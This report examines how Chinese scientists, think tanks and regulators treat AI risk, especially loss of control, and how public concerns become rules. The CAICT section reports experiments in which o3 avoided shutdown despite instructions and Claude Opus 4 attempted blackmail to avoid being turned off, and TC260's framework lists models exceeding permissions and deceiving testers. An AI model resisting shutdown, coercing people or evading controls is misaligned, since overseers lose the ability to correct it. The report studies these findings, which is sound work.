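Foreign guests can be blunter than officials. At a flagship forum in 2026, Bengio called for mandatory safety verification, standard ways of managing risk, and a fair distribution of AI's benefits, according to a press release in Daily News' *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026). Chinese officials often talk about distributing the benefits fairly, but few Chinese developers would welcome mandatory verification.

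Observers had different impressions of the 2026 conference. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo writes that the safety community had matured a great deal in a year. Scientists in Shanghai were building tools to test frontier models, while those in Beijing were working out which risks to test for. One leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

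In the same collection, Alvin Wang Graylin found that company laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of obeying government rules and gave little priority to loss of control. Several of the people he met complained that American limits on chips left them less computing power for safety tests, though companies that want more chips have an interest in making this argument.

Triolo and Graylin were mostly describing different people, since Triolo's evidence comes from research institutes and public laboratories, and Graylin's from companies and people close to regulators. Graylin also noticed that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control. A visitor could therefore hear a lot about that risk in the safety forums and very little from the companies that build the models. Lee likewise concludes that China's frontier-risk researchers have far less institutional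 authority than its security and industrial bureaucracies.

### Do scientists change their message for different audiences?

Huang Tiejun has discussed advanced AI in public for longer than most. He is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute that holds an annual conference in Beijing. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows his statements over a decade.

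In 2015 Huang wrote that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity but admitted it might be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. They identified three sources of risk: people can't interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" might be uncontrollable.

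Two years later Huang signed an open letter from the US-based Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he was saying that people should respond to a sharper spear by building a stronger shield, not by blunting the spear.

Huang's support for a pause and his call to press on are hard to reconcile, but he doesn't seem to have hidden either position from foreign or Chinese audiences. In the same 2025 interview, he showed no sign of regretting that he signed the letter and credited it with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI released several other major models in the meantime.

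The gap between Huang's speeches and his institute's work is bigger. He has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. His institute, the Beijing Academy of AI, has not become a major producer of safety research.

Zhou Bowen's message has been more consistent, although the amount of detail varies.

| When | Where | What Zhou emphasised |
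|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | WAIC | Safety and ability should improve at the same rate, like a line at 45 degrees on a graph; developers should set warning lines and red lines |
| Later | Technical paper | Three layers of safety methods, from basic training to systems that reflect on human values |
| July 2025 | WAIC | A five-level scale and a set of safety projects called SafeWork |
| March 2026 | First meeting of a standards group on AI safety | "Anticipating frontier risks in advance"; countries recognising one another's test results |
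| July 2026 | WAIC | Continuous testing of models and agents throughout their development |

At the standards group he chairs, Zhou asked for things a committee could write into a document, according to Concordia AI. At WAIC, he announced new projects. His laboratory produces many of China's evaluations of dangerous AI abilities, so he has results to support his speeches. He also has a stake in the subject, since a government worried about dangerous AI is likely to want more of his laboratory's testing.

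The case of Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, shows how much the record of scientists' views depends on the venue. Before WAIC 2025, he, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary. The official account quotes the foreign guests as saying little more than that AI's "opportunities come with challenges". That same week, Yao and Hinton signed a statement warning that advanced AI might deceive people and escape their control, a worry the official account doesn't convey.

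Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped found AI research in China, argues that control and intelligence conflict, because people who want intelligent machines must give them some freedom and initiative. His view fits awkwardly with Chinese leaders' calls for AI that is always under human control. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that researchers had already lost control of neural networks while those networks were still rudimentary. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

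*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds it unlikely that such statements are a show for foreigners, because many of them come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no promotion in English. Some scientists may still speak up mainly to appear far-sighted, especially if they came to the subject recently and have little to say about it. Scientists also avoid contradicting firm Party policy, but they have considerable freedom to say what they think where the Party has not settled its view.

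### Has anyone argued back?

The same essay's sharper criticism is that the ideas of Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo, though broadly reasonable, have not been through the kind of hard public argument that safety researchers have on the English-language forum LessWrong.

Huang's 2021 paper has the best examples of problems that a determined critic would probably have caught before publication. It recommends "meta-learning", which means training a system to learn how to learn, on the circular grounds that this will let the system learn to learn. It uses "consciousness" in one place for something AI needs and in another for something that makes AI dangerous. It also proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then says that this would be extremely difficult and that only a complete copy of a human brain would work.

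Zhou says that developers should "make safe AI" instead of making AI safe afterwards. Making safe AI usually implies building a new kind of system whose behaviour people can understand or guarantee, but the main model from his SafeWork project was trained in much the same way as other leading models.

One reader of the essay thought Chinese thinking on the subject looked "narrow and shallow", given that these were the senior figures. The reader searched a map of scientific literature from Georgetown's CSET and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which China accounted for more than 10% of papers. Most concerned older technical problems, such as tricking image classifiers. Concordia AI's figures suggest that younger groups have since worked on newer problems.

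The criticism applies better to speeches and essays than to recent technical papers. Conference reviewers often reject papers, and other teams can rerun experiments, whereas the audience at WAIC cannot reject a keynote. Critics can also raise specific objections to the agent replication study, such as that its scenarios were unrealistic or that the researchers misread a model's intentions.

Chinese experts disagree about AI risk but often don't answer one another. A few months after Zheng's warning at WAIC, the state-affiliated think tank published its ranking of loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Zheng worried about AI that runs its own training, while the AI company Zhipu said in 2026 that it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. They disagree about one of the most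 important questions in the field, and in an open debate both sides would have to give reasons.

Some of the frankest writing appears outside scientific venues. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a personal blog post that went viral. Irene Zhang translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu expected AI to match his specialist programming skills within a year. He kept working on AI anyway because he thought other companies would build the same systems if he stopped.

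Liu imagined one future in which AI frees everyone from want under communism, and another in which a few companies keep the best systems for themselves. He stopped partway through describing the communist future because he feared censors would block the post. A scientist can therefore share doubts about the AI race with a large audience, but may have to leave out part of the argument.

### Money, language and foreign contact

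Almost all the scientists in this debate work for an institution such as a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company. In an essay described by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". Chinese donors gave charities goods and money worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion of that, but nobody has published how much went to AI safety.

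Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under China's law on overseas NGOs, a foreign non-profit may run or fund activities in China only if it registers an office there or works on temporary projects through a Chinese partner, whose bank account receives the money. These rules favour researchers at established institutions, which can act as partners, and make it harder for an outsider to earn a living by criticising those institutions.

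Contact with foreign scientists continues nevertheless. The protein study had co-authors at Stanford and Princeton, and Hinton and Bengio have spoken in Shanghai. A January 2019 headline in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, described China's AI researchers as "relatively isolated". Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports that about 60% of AI papers involved more than one institution, and puts cross-border collaboration at 29.9%. These figures cover AI research in general, and they don't count scientists who turned down an invitation abroad or failed to get permission to accept one.

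Language is a simpler obstacle. Foreign researchers can read the technical papers, but they will miss most of the speeches, interviews and essays unless someone translates them. In June 2025 the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing he suspected China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks of AI, although Huang had published his article on the superbrain ten years earlier.

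## Which think tanks and state bodies write about AI risk?

Most Chinese think tanks that write about AI risk belong to a ministry, a university or a company. The two most useful for following official thinking are CAICT, which tests AI models for the industry ministry, and TC260, which writes standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. CAICT rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority in November 2025, while TC260 has made it more prominent in each annual edition of its AI safety framework.

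### Whom each body answers to

| Body | Parent or backer | Main intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT; China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The ministry and the companies it promotes |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Ministry of State Security | Security and foreign policy officials |
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council, China's cabinet | Officials, lawmakers and other scholars |
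| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS); Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University | Diplomats and foreign specialists |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) | Fudan University | Conference delegates and officials, Chinese and foreign |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | AI researchers and standards writers |
| Tencent Research Institute | Tencent | Companies, officials and WeChat readers |
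| Concordia AI | None | AI safety specialists in China and abroad |
| TC260 | China's national standards body, with guidance from the CAC | Regulators and AI companies |

CAICT has to be useful to the companies its ministry promotes. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a January report on how industry should manage AI risks, thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a bank and two mobile operators for their help. It presents unsolved safety problems as a serious obstacle to benefiting from AI. CCID serves the same ministry and has the same reason to write about risk as a problem for industry.

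CICIR is harder to follow from outside. It is the research arm of the Ministry of State Security and can send officials internal reference reports, which never reach the public. Its published articles may therefore leave out some of its advice.

Scholars at CASS publish some bold proposals. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, who helps run the academy's research on internet law, argued in a journal essay that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI systems. Concordia AI reports that Zhou called this power a "safety valve", wanted strict conditions on its use, and cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival. Zhou also conceded that China's legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

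Tsinghua's two centres work mainly with foreigners. In early 2026 they joined Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups in hosting a private workshop on preparing for crises caused by advanced AI. It was held on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. The Institute for AI International Governance also published the account that described the Sanders panel as a joint warning.

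Fudan's centre produced two very different reports for the same forum at WAIC 2026, and a foreign reader who saw only one would get a misleading idea of the centre's interests. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) describes a world in which governments are putting development first. It notes that Britain and the United States have renamed their AI safety institutes, and devotes two of its four parts to cooperation between rich and poor countries. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026) is about artificial superintelligence, and lists experts from CASS and a state electronics standards institute alongside university scholars.

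Shanghai AI Laboratory mostly publishes experiments. In autumn 2025 its researchers and two partner institutions tested whether seven leading models could carry out realistic cyberattacks. Some models exploited a single simple weakness, but none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. By September 2026, however, TC260 was citing tests in which advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks.

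Tencent Research Institute writes about risk from the point of view of a company that sells AI. Its 2024 report on the security and ethics of large models drew on a list of ten critical software vulnerabilities from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international group of security specialists. ChinAI noticed the same list in CAICT's January 2026 report. The list may appeal to companies partly because engineers can fix most such vulnerabilities without slowing AI development.

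Concordia AI is the exception because it has no parent ministry, university or AI company. It has published its English newsletter since 2023, and it also tests models, advises on international governance and organises meetings. The *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper have covered its platform for monitoring dangerous AI abilities. It still needs good relations with officials to hold a forum at WAIC, so it is less free to criticise them than a foreign campaign group is.

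Some of China's best-known AI thinkers built CnAISDA, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

### CAICT: very severe, but not soon

CAICT published a 58-page report on AI *anquan* on 24 November 2025. It described resistance to alignment and self-awareness as two kinds of "frontier risks" in models. As an example of self-awareness, it mentioned AI agents that had talked to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because programs routinely exchange data in such forms.

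CAICT proposed ranking risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI, this produced four levels:

- **High priority:** severe harms that are likely and already appear in current systems. CAICT gave no examples.
- **Medium:** leaks of data from chatbots in certain industries, which are likely but less severe.
- **Medium to low:** self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence, which would be very severe but are unlikely in the near term.
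- **Low:** risks from applications that are still experimental, or whose effects would be limited.

The order depends heavily on how much weight each factor gets. Suppose a data leak does 1 unit of harm and is 90% likely, while loss of control does 1,000 units of harm and is 1% likely. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives 0.9 for the leak and 10 for loss of control, so loss of control should come first. CAICT put it second. Its researchers must either have thought loss of control far less likely than 1% or have given extreme severity less weight than this calculation does.

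The near-term emphasis makes sense for a ministry deciding which products to test next year, but it is less suitable for planning research, because a method for controlling very capable AI may take many years to develop. CAICT partly recognised this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

CAICT also had evidence that some of the behaviour was no longer hypothetical. Its January 2026 report describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided being shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow it. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail people who planned to turn it off in up to 84% of trials. Researchers had set up these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict what happens in ordinary use. Both experiments predate the November ranking, so the January report is not evidence that CAICT changed its mind.

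CAICT's November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had previously stressed those risks in public. Three days later, a government white paper on arms control said that risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses were becoming "increasingly prominent". It appears to be the first document issued directly by the central government to highlight this danger. Someone who read only CAICT's report might have concluded that Chinese officials were not interested in it.

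#### What CAICT tests

CAICT mainly tests models for nearer-term dangers. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source models that write code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

When the testers checked whether someone without expertise could get a model to write a working attack, 32.7% of attempts succeeded, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When they used more advanced tricks to get round the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. The models resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes in 53.7% of cases.

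CAICT published most of the results without saying which models they belonged to, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out. Companies could learn from the results without public embarrassment, but customers could not use them to avoid the two riskiest models. For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates. Companies that expect to do badly have little reason to register, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is.

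In February 2026 CAICT expanded its benchmark, the set of tests it uses to compare models, with plans to cover deception, loss of control, self-awareness, misuse in dangerous fields and the safety of AI agents. Concordia AI found that the test categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these. The year's first results were for agents that run on personal devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

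The original benchmark of April 2024 also included frontier risks, such as whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. In 2025 CAICT published results only on hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and coding. Its published results are therefore a better guide to its priorities than what it says it can test.

### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI safety governance framework every September since 2024. All three versions discuss loss of control. The first listed it last among future dangers, while the latest discusses it by describing what models already do.

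| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it appears** | Last entry in the list of risks | A new governing principle, an appendix and the list of wider social risks | The preface, a governing principle and the sections on current models and agents |
| **What might happen** | AI copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control | A sudden leap in intelligence leads to the same struggle for control | Models exceed their permissions, deceive testers or refuse instructions |
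| **When** | In the future | Possibly in the future | Already in some tests and incidents |
| **Main safeguards** | General measures on data, testing and monitoring | Human control at critical stages; emergency switches | Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) listed loss of control under ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. It covered self-replication, self-awareness and an attempt "to seize control from humans" in one sentence.

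Version 2.0 kept that scenario but added that AI's abilities might jump unexpectedly, a possibility that TC260 said "cannot be excluded" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The new principle called for trustworthy applications and for preventing loss of control. TC260 also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer. These would help only if the system could not disable them, and some models tried to do so in the experiments that CAICT described.

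Version 3.0 deals with that problem more directly. TC260 now lists unexpected behaviour as a risk inside the model, alongside hallucinations and weak safeguards. It also warns, in a separate entry, that an agent with a legitimate goal might decide on its own to attack another computer system, and could cause a large-scale incident without warning. Engineers can test for these risks, unlike self-awareness, which has no agreed test.

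A smaller change in TC260's wording may matter as much. In 2024 it promised "timely measures" against risks to national security, the public interest and people's rights. By 2026 it had added risks to human survival and development to that list. It also called for research into rules that countries could agree on for catastrophic AI risks.

The framework is still not binding, and the documents TC260 writes to put it into practice are more cautious. A week after version 2.0 came out, the committee published a guide to grading and responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI reports that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. In May 2026 TC260 released ethics and safety guidelines that emphasise human leadership over AI systems. The World Internet Conference (2026) website describes them as a "reference technical document".

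The yearly updates may also serve the CAC's interests. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's technical authority to keep its own influence over AI policy. If so, the CAC would have a reason to publish a new version every year even if the risks had hardly changed. That motive doesn't explain why the passages on loss of control have become more specific.

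#### Zhou Bowen's working group

On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, led by Zhou Bowen. Until then, AI had shared a group with other new technologies, such as quantum computing.

A scientist who studies frontier risks chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from CAICT (under the industry ministry), the national cybersecurity emergency team (under the CAC), a police research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, and a centre that evaluates IT security. WG9 therefore gives ministries that often compete over AI policy a place to settle technical questions together.

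Its early agenda was fairly conventional. Concordia AI lists TC260's six priorities for 2026:

- grading the security risks of AI applications;
- assessing how well organisations manage AI security;
- services that imitate human personality;
- agent safety;
- guardrails, meaning software that blocks unsafe inputs or outputs;
- data security and personal information.

Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks, but loss of control is not a separate item on the list. The closest item is agent safety. A 90-page TC260 report on agents identified 11 security threats, mostly immediate problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. It also recommended limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI. WG9 could turn those recommendations into standards without first deciding whether AI might one day try to take over.

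### How official is a text?

A foreign reader who finds a Chinese warning about loss of control over AI needs to know whether it reflects the views of one scholar, an institution or the leadership. Who wrote it, who published it, when it appeared in relation to a leaders' meeting, whether state media repeated it, and whether a standard or rule adopted its ideas can help show this.

The table shows the results of this test for three texts from 2026. In the first, an article on research topics in AI law, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law warned of "systemic and extreme" risks, including loss of control, and called for early warning and emergency procedures.

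| | Legal scholars' article | Framework 3.0 | Xi's speech at WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Author** | University scholars and invited experts | TC260, with state institutes and companies | The Party's leader |
| **Publisher** | The university | A national standards committee, under CAC guidance | The Chinese government, as part of a state-backed conference |
| **Timing** | No clear link to a leaders' meeting | Ten days before the expected date of a Trump–Xi summit | The speech was itself a leaders' event |
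| **State media** | Widely reshared | Xinhua, China Daily and national radio covered it | The main Party theory journal ran an essay on human control the day before |
| **Adoption** | China has not passed a general AI law | Regulators may use it as a benchmark | TC260 called for early warning systems two months later, as Xi had |

Xi's speech is the most official of the three, and the scholars' article is the least. The framework falls between them. It has institutional approval, but TC260 can revise it every year and companies do not have to follow it.

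The author and publisher are usually the easiest things to check, although an impressive title can mislead. Zhou Hui works for a state academy, but published the essay in an academic journal and admitted that other legal scholars disagreed. The essay is evidence that a well-placed scholar can propose a power to halt AI development, but not that the State Council wants that power.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, ten days before Graylin and colleagues expected Presidents Trump and Xi to meet. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because version 3.0 would probably have come out at about that time anyway. TC260 had released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both during the annual cybersecurity week. Officials may still have adjusted the text with the summit in mind.

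**Repetition in state media** shows that officials want people to know about a text, but several articles may share one source. Xinhua credited its notice about version 3.0 to the CAC's WeChat account. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from the state television programme *News 1+1* reposted by 华侨网, relies on Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar China Daily also quoted. These reports are good evidence of a publicity campaign, but not of agreement among independent experts.

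Commentary on a regulator's own website deserves more attention because the regulator chose to publish it, even if under someone else's name. After version 2.0 was released, the CAC's site published an article by Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called the new emphasis on keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

**Adoption** is the strongest sign, because other institutions have to act on the text. Even a change in leaders' vocabulary can be informative. TC260's Version 2.0 introduced a category of "derivative" risks (衍生), which included AI escaping human control. Ten months later, Xi distinguished "inherent" from "derivative" risks at WAIC, according to DigiChina, which translates the second term as "secondary". Xi's speechwriters may have taken the terms from TC260, or both may have drawn on an earlier source.

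The same test helps with the apparent conflict between CAICT and TC260. CAICT's ranking reflects the priorities of an industry ministry institute in late 2025. TC260's Version 3.0 should count for more because it is newer, involved more institutions and had the main AI regulator's guidance. But TC260 didn't rank loss of control against other risks, and may well agree with CAICT that data leaks need attention first. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Beijing had put AI safety up for discussion but had not made up its mind.

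### What a dozen insiders worry about

Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes two polls of about 12 Chinese specialists who inform regulation or company policy. The specialists ranked seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade.

The effect on jobs rose from sixth in early 2024 to second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five. Those five included catastrophic risk, so the specialists, like CAICT, put more immediate harms first.

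Sheehan calls the polls "very unscientific" and warns that the participants are not representative and may not have given their real views. People who meet an American researcher are probably more internationally minded than the average official. With a dozen participants, two or three people can change the ranking, and some of the change between polls may reflect differences in who took part.

A ranking measures only relative concern. Jobs could rise from sixth to second because people became more worried about jobs, less worried about other things, or both. Someone who ranks catastrophic risk fifth may still consider it serious.

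The polls on jobs would be weak evidence on their own, but published official documents show a similar change. In 2024 TC260 wrote vaguely that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". A year later it predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment, and the national five-year plan mentioned the issue in March.

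The polls are less useful for judging current concern about loss of control, because the second took place months before Xi's speech and version 3.0. Repeating that poll with the same people would show whether those texts reflected a wider change of opinion.

### How translators choose

Most foreigners see only a small part of this writing. Some institutions decide which part by publishing in English. TC260 prints an English translation of its framework after the Chinese text, and Fudan's centre issued English editions of its reports for WAIC. Zhou Hui's essay reached foreign readers only because someone summarised it, and CICIR's internal reports do not reach them.

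ChinAI, the newsletter by the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, lets readers vote on what he should translate. In early 2026 they chose CAICT's governance report, which gives the government-affiliated institute's view of AI risk, over "The People who Resist AI", the article Ding had hoped they would pick. He translated the first half of the report that week and left the second for later.

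Concordia AI selects items for its newsletter, AI Safety in China, by subject. It said in the first issue that the newsletter would concentrate on extreme risks from frontier models, so jobs receive much less attention. Of the 12 items listed from late May to the end of October 2026, only one mentions employment in its headline or subtitle, and there it comes after a main story on export controls. A reader who relied on the newsletter would learn a great deal about loss of control but could easily miss the risk to jobs, which Sheehan's specialists ranked second.

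Concordia AI's newsletter does report evidence that weakens the case that China is concerned about extreme risks. It drew attention to CAICT's low ranking of loss of control. It also noted that official summaries of the main sessions at the 2025 World Internet Conference barely mentioned AI, even though an expert committee there had warned of threats to human survival.

Two newsletters may give readers different impressions of the same report. Concordia AI's summary of CAICT's November report discussed the ranking of loss of control at length. Ding's main points in ChinAI did not mention the ranking, but highlighted the anonymous test results and a flaw that made DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly about a simple-looking question.

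Summaries of framework 2.0 differed in the same way. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for European standards specialists, highlighted the finer classification of risks and the new grading system. Sheehan and Singer emphasised open-source models, jobs and catastrophic risks. Because each summary suited its readers, comparing the frameworks themselves is a better way to judge how much China cares about loss of control.

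Selection can also mislead specialists. In 2025 Ding concluded from CAICT's published results that its safety benchmark had shrunk to focus largely on hallucinations. He had missed the detailed tests of coding models, and he corrected the mistake in his newsletter after finding them.

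## How does a concern about AI become a rule?

In the best-documented cases, a concern about AI became a Chinese rule after a visible event angered the public or alarmed the Party and experts put the complaint into terms a regulator could write into a rule. Delivery riders gained a clause in the 2021 algorithm rules this way. Tencent probably influenced the name and scope of the rules on deepfakes. A 2024 outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan drew officials' attention to AI and jobs. Frontier AI risk has no comparable group of victims, so whether it becomes a rule depends more on experts, technical standards and private advice.

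### The policy funnel

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, worked backwards from finished rules to find out where their clauses came from. He describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers:

1. Real-world events, technologies and economic conditions create a need for a rule and limit the options.
2. Party ideology and Xi Jinping's views affect how officials understand the problem. Xi sets the general direction but does not appear to write AI rules himself.
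3. In the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and members of the public argue about solutions, and companies try to steer or weaken them.
4. The bureaucracy drafts the rule, negotiates over it and issues it.

The 2021 rules began with the news app Toutiao, whose algorithms chose what each user read. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for a prominent story. The *People's Daily* replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee led by CAICT. The committee drafted requirements for recommendation algorithms and studied deepfakes.

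Sheehan warns that ideas "often pinball forward and backward" through the layers. In this case the CAC, in the bottom layer, commissioned work in the layer above. Then in December 2020 the Party's Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as subjects for new rules. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC, which had itself advocated for the instructions it received.

One of the CAC's bureaus drafts a rule with help from outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred. The CAC circulates the draft to its other bureaus and then to other ministries, publishes it for comment, revises it and consults the ministries again. An agency that co-signs the final version may add its own provisions. For example, the final algorithm rules gained a clause against monopolistic practices after the antitrust regulator joined as a signatory.

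Working backwards from finished rules can identify a magazine article that led to a clause, but it misses similar articles that did not. The cases below therefore cannot show how often public anger leads to a rule.

### Delivery riders

About 6 million people delivered restaurant meals in China in 2020, nearly all for the platforms Meituan and Ele.me. Algorithms set the workers' routes, deadlines and pay.

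The concern first appeared in academic research. The sociologist Sun Ping and other labour scholars had spent years surveying delivery riders and studying how the algorithms affected them. In September 2020 *Renwu*, a magazine that belongs to a state-owned publishing house, ran a long article called "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". It drew on the sociologists' work and described riders who ran red lights to avoid being late. One had watched a bus kill another rider and had not stopped, because his own order was overdue.

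The article then spread across social media. Ele.me responded by letting customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators objected that these changes only moved the burden to customers. State media joined in, and a well-known television presenter told the platforms to treat riders as "people, not machines".

The following summer, on 7 July 2021, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies told them to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC published its draft rules in August and signed the final version on 31 December. Article 20 requires companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' rights to pay and rest.

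Sheehan's evidence for the link is unusually direct, because advisers who helped with the drafting told him that the article and the outcry had led to the worker provisions. The CAC had no obvious reason of its own to regulate working hours, so their account is more believable. But the complaint also suited Xi's "common prosperity" campaign, under which officials were already cracking down on large technology companies. The same article might have had less effect in a year when the government wanted to reassure those companies.

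It is less clear that the formal comment period contributed anything. In his chronology, Sheehan places the worker provisions in the August draft, but elsewhere he lists Article 20 among the later additions. If the chronology is right, the riders had won their clause before the CAC asked for public comment.

The rule had some effect on the companies. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan reported that it now calculated four delivery times and used the longest. But anecdotal evidence suggests that the work remains exhausting and insecure. Riders could not safely press their own case because police often detained strike leaders, and they gained a legal protection after a journalist had spoken for them.

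### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and people argued about copyright and the right to control one's own likeness. Within two days the user had apologised and removed the video. By April the debate had reached the legislature, where a subcommittee proposed a ban on using information technology to forge someone's likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and in November the CAC issued hurried rules requiring labels on fabricated audio and video.

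Tencent owned streaming platforms, a film studio and popular games, all of which could use AI-generated media, so it had reason to worry about how the technology would be regulated. In May 2020 its think tank, Tencent Research Institute, argued in a report that "deepfake" was an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole technology. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead and described uses in entertainment, education and health care. It acknowledged the danger of fraud and misinformation but urged governments not to rush into regulation.

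Chinese state media had never used the term "deep synthesis" before. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the draft rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published in January 2022 used the new term.

Nobody outside the process knows exactly how the term got there. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, attributes it to business lobbying and cites Sheehan's first paper on the funnel. In the later, more detailed paper, Sheehan leaves open whether Tencent's staff pressed officials to adopt the term or officials picked it up from other people's writing. The dates make Tencent's influence likely but do not prove direct lobbying.

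Tencent may also have got more regulation than it wanted. Officials had worried mainly about face-swapping, but "deep synthesis" also covered AI-generated text and edited images. The CAC may have planned broad rules anyway, but Tencent's report gave it a ready-made list of things to regulate. The CAC finished the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so on paper they already applied to chatbots.

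### Robotaxis in Wuhan

The Wuhan case is harder to judge because part of the story comes from private conversations. The public record begins in 2024, when the technology company Baidu was expanding its robotaxi service in the city. In late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of taking drivers' "rice bowls", or livelihoods. The letter was more about ride-hailing apps than robotaxis, but social media users focused on the robotaxis. About two weeks later one of Baidu's cars hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about rice bowls became a top trending topic.

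Scanlon (2026) reports in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that taxi drivers petitioned the city to restrict the service, and that the authorities stopped approving new vehicles and new cities for several months.

Someone privately told Sheehan a more dramatic version, in which drivers organised a kind of strike by ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. He searched for a record of this and found none. It may be a rumour, or censors may have removed every mention, though he thinks that would be unusual. Sheehan also heard that Vice Premier He Lifeng had become personally worried about jobs and commissioned a study, but Sheehan places this "firmly in the realm of rumor".

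He is more confident that Wuhan changed official thinking, because several influential policy specialists told him so independently. None of them has said so in public, and people in the same small community may have repeated the story to one another.

The next steps are on the record:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | State Council | Called for employment risk assessments in its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy |
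| Late 2025 | A national standards group | Finalised a voluntary standard with general guidance on assessing how generative AI affects jobs |
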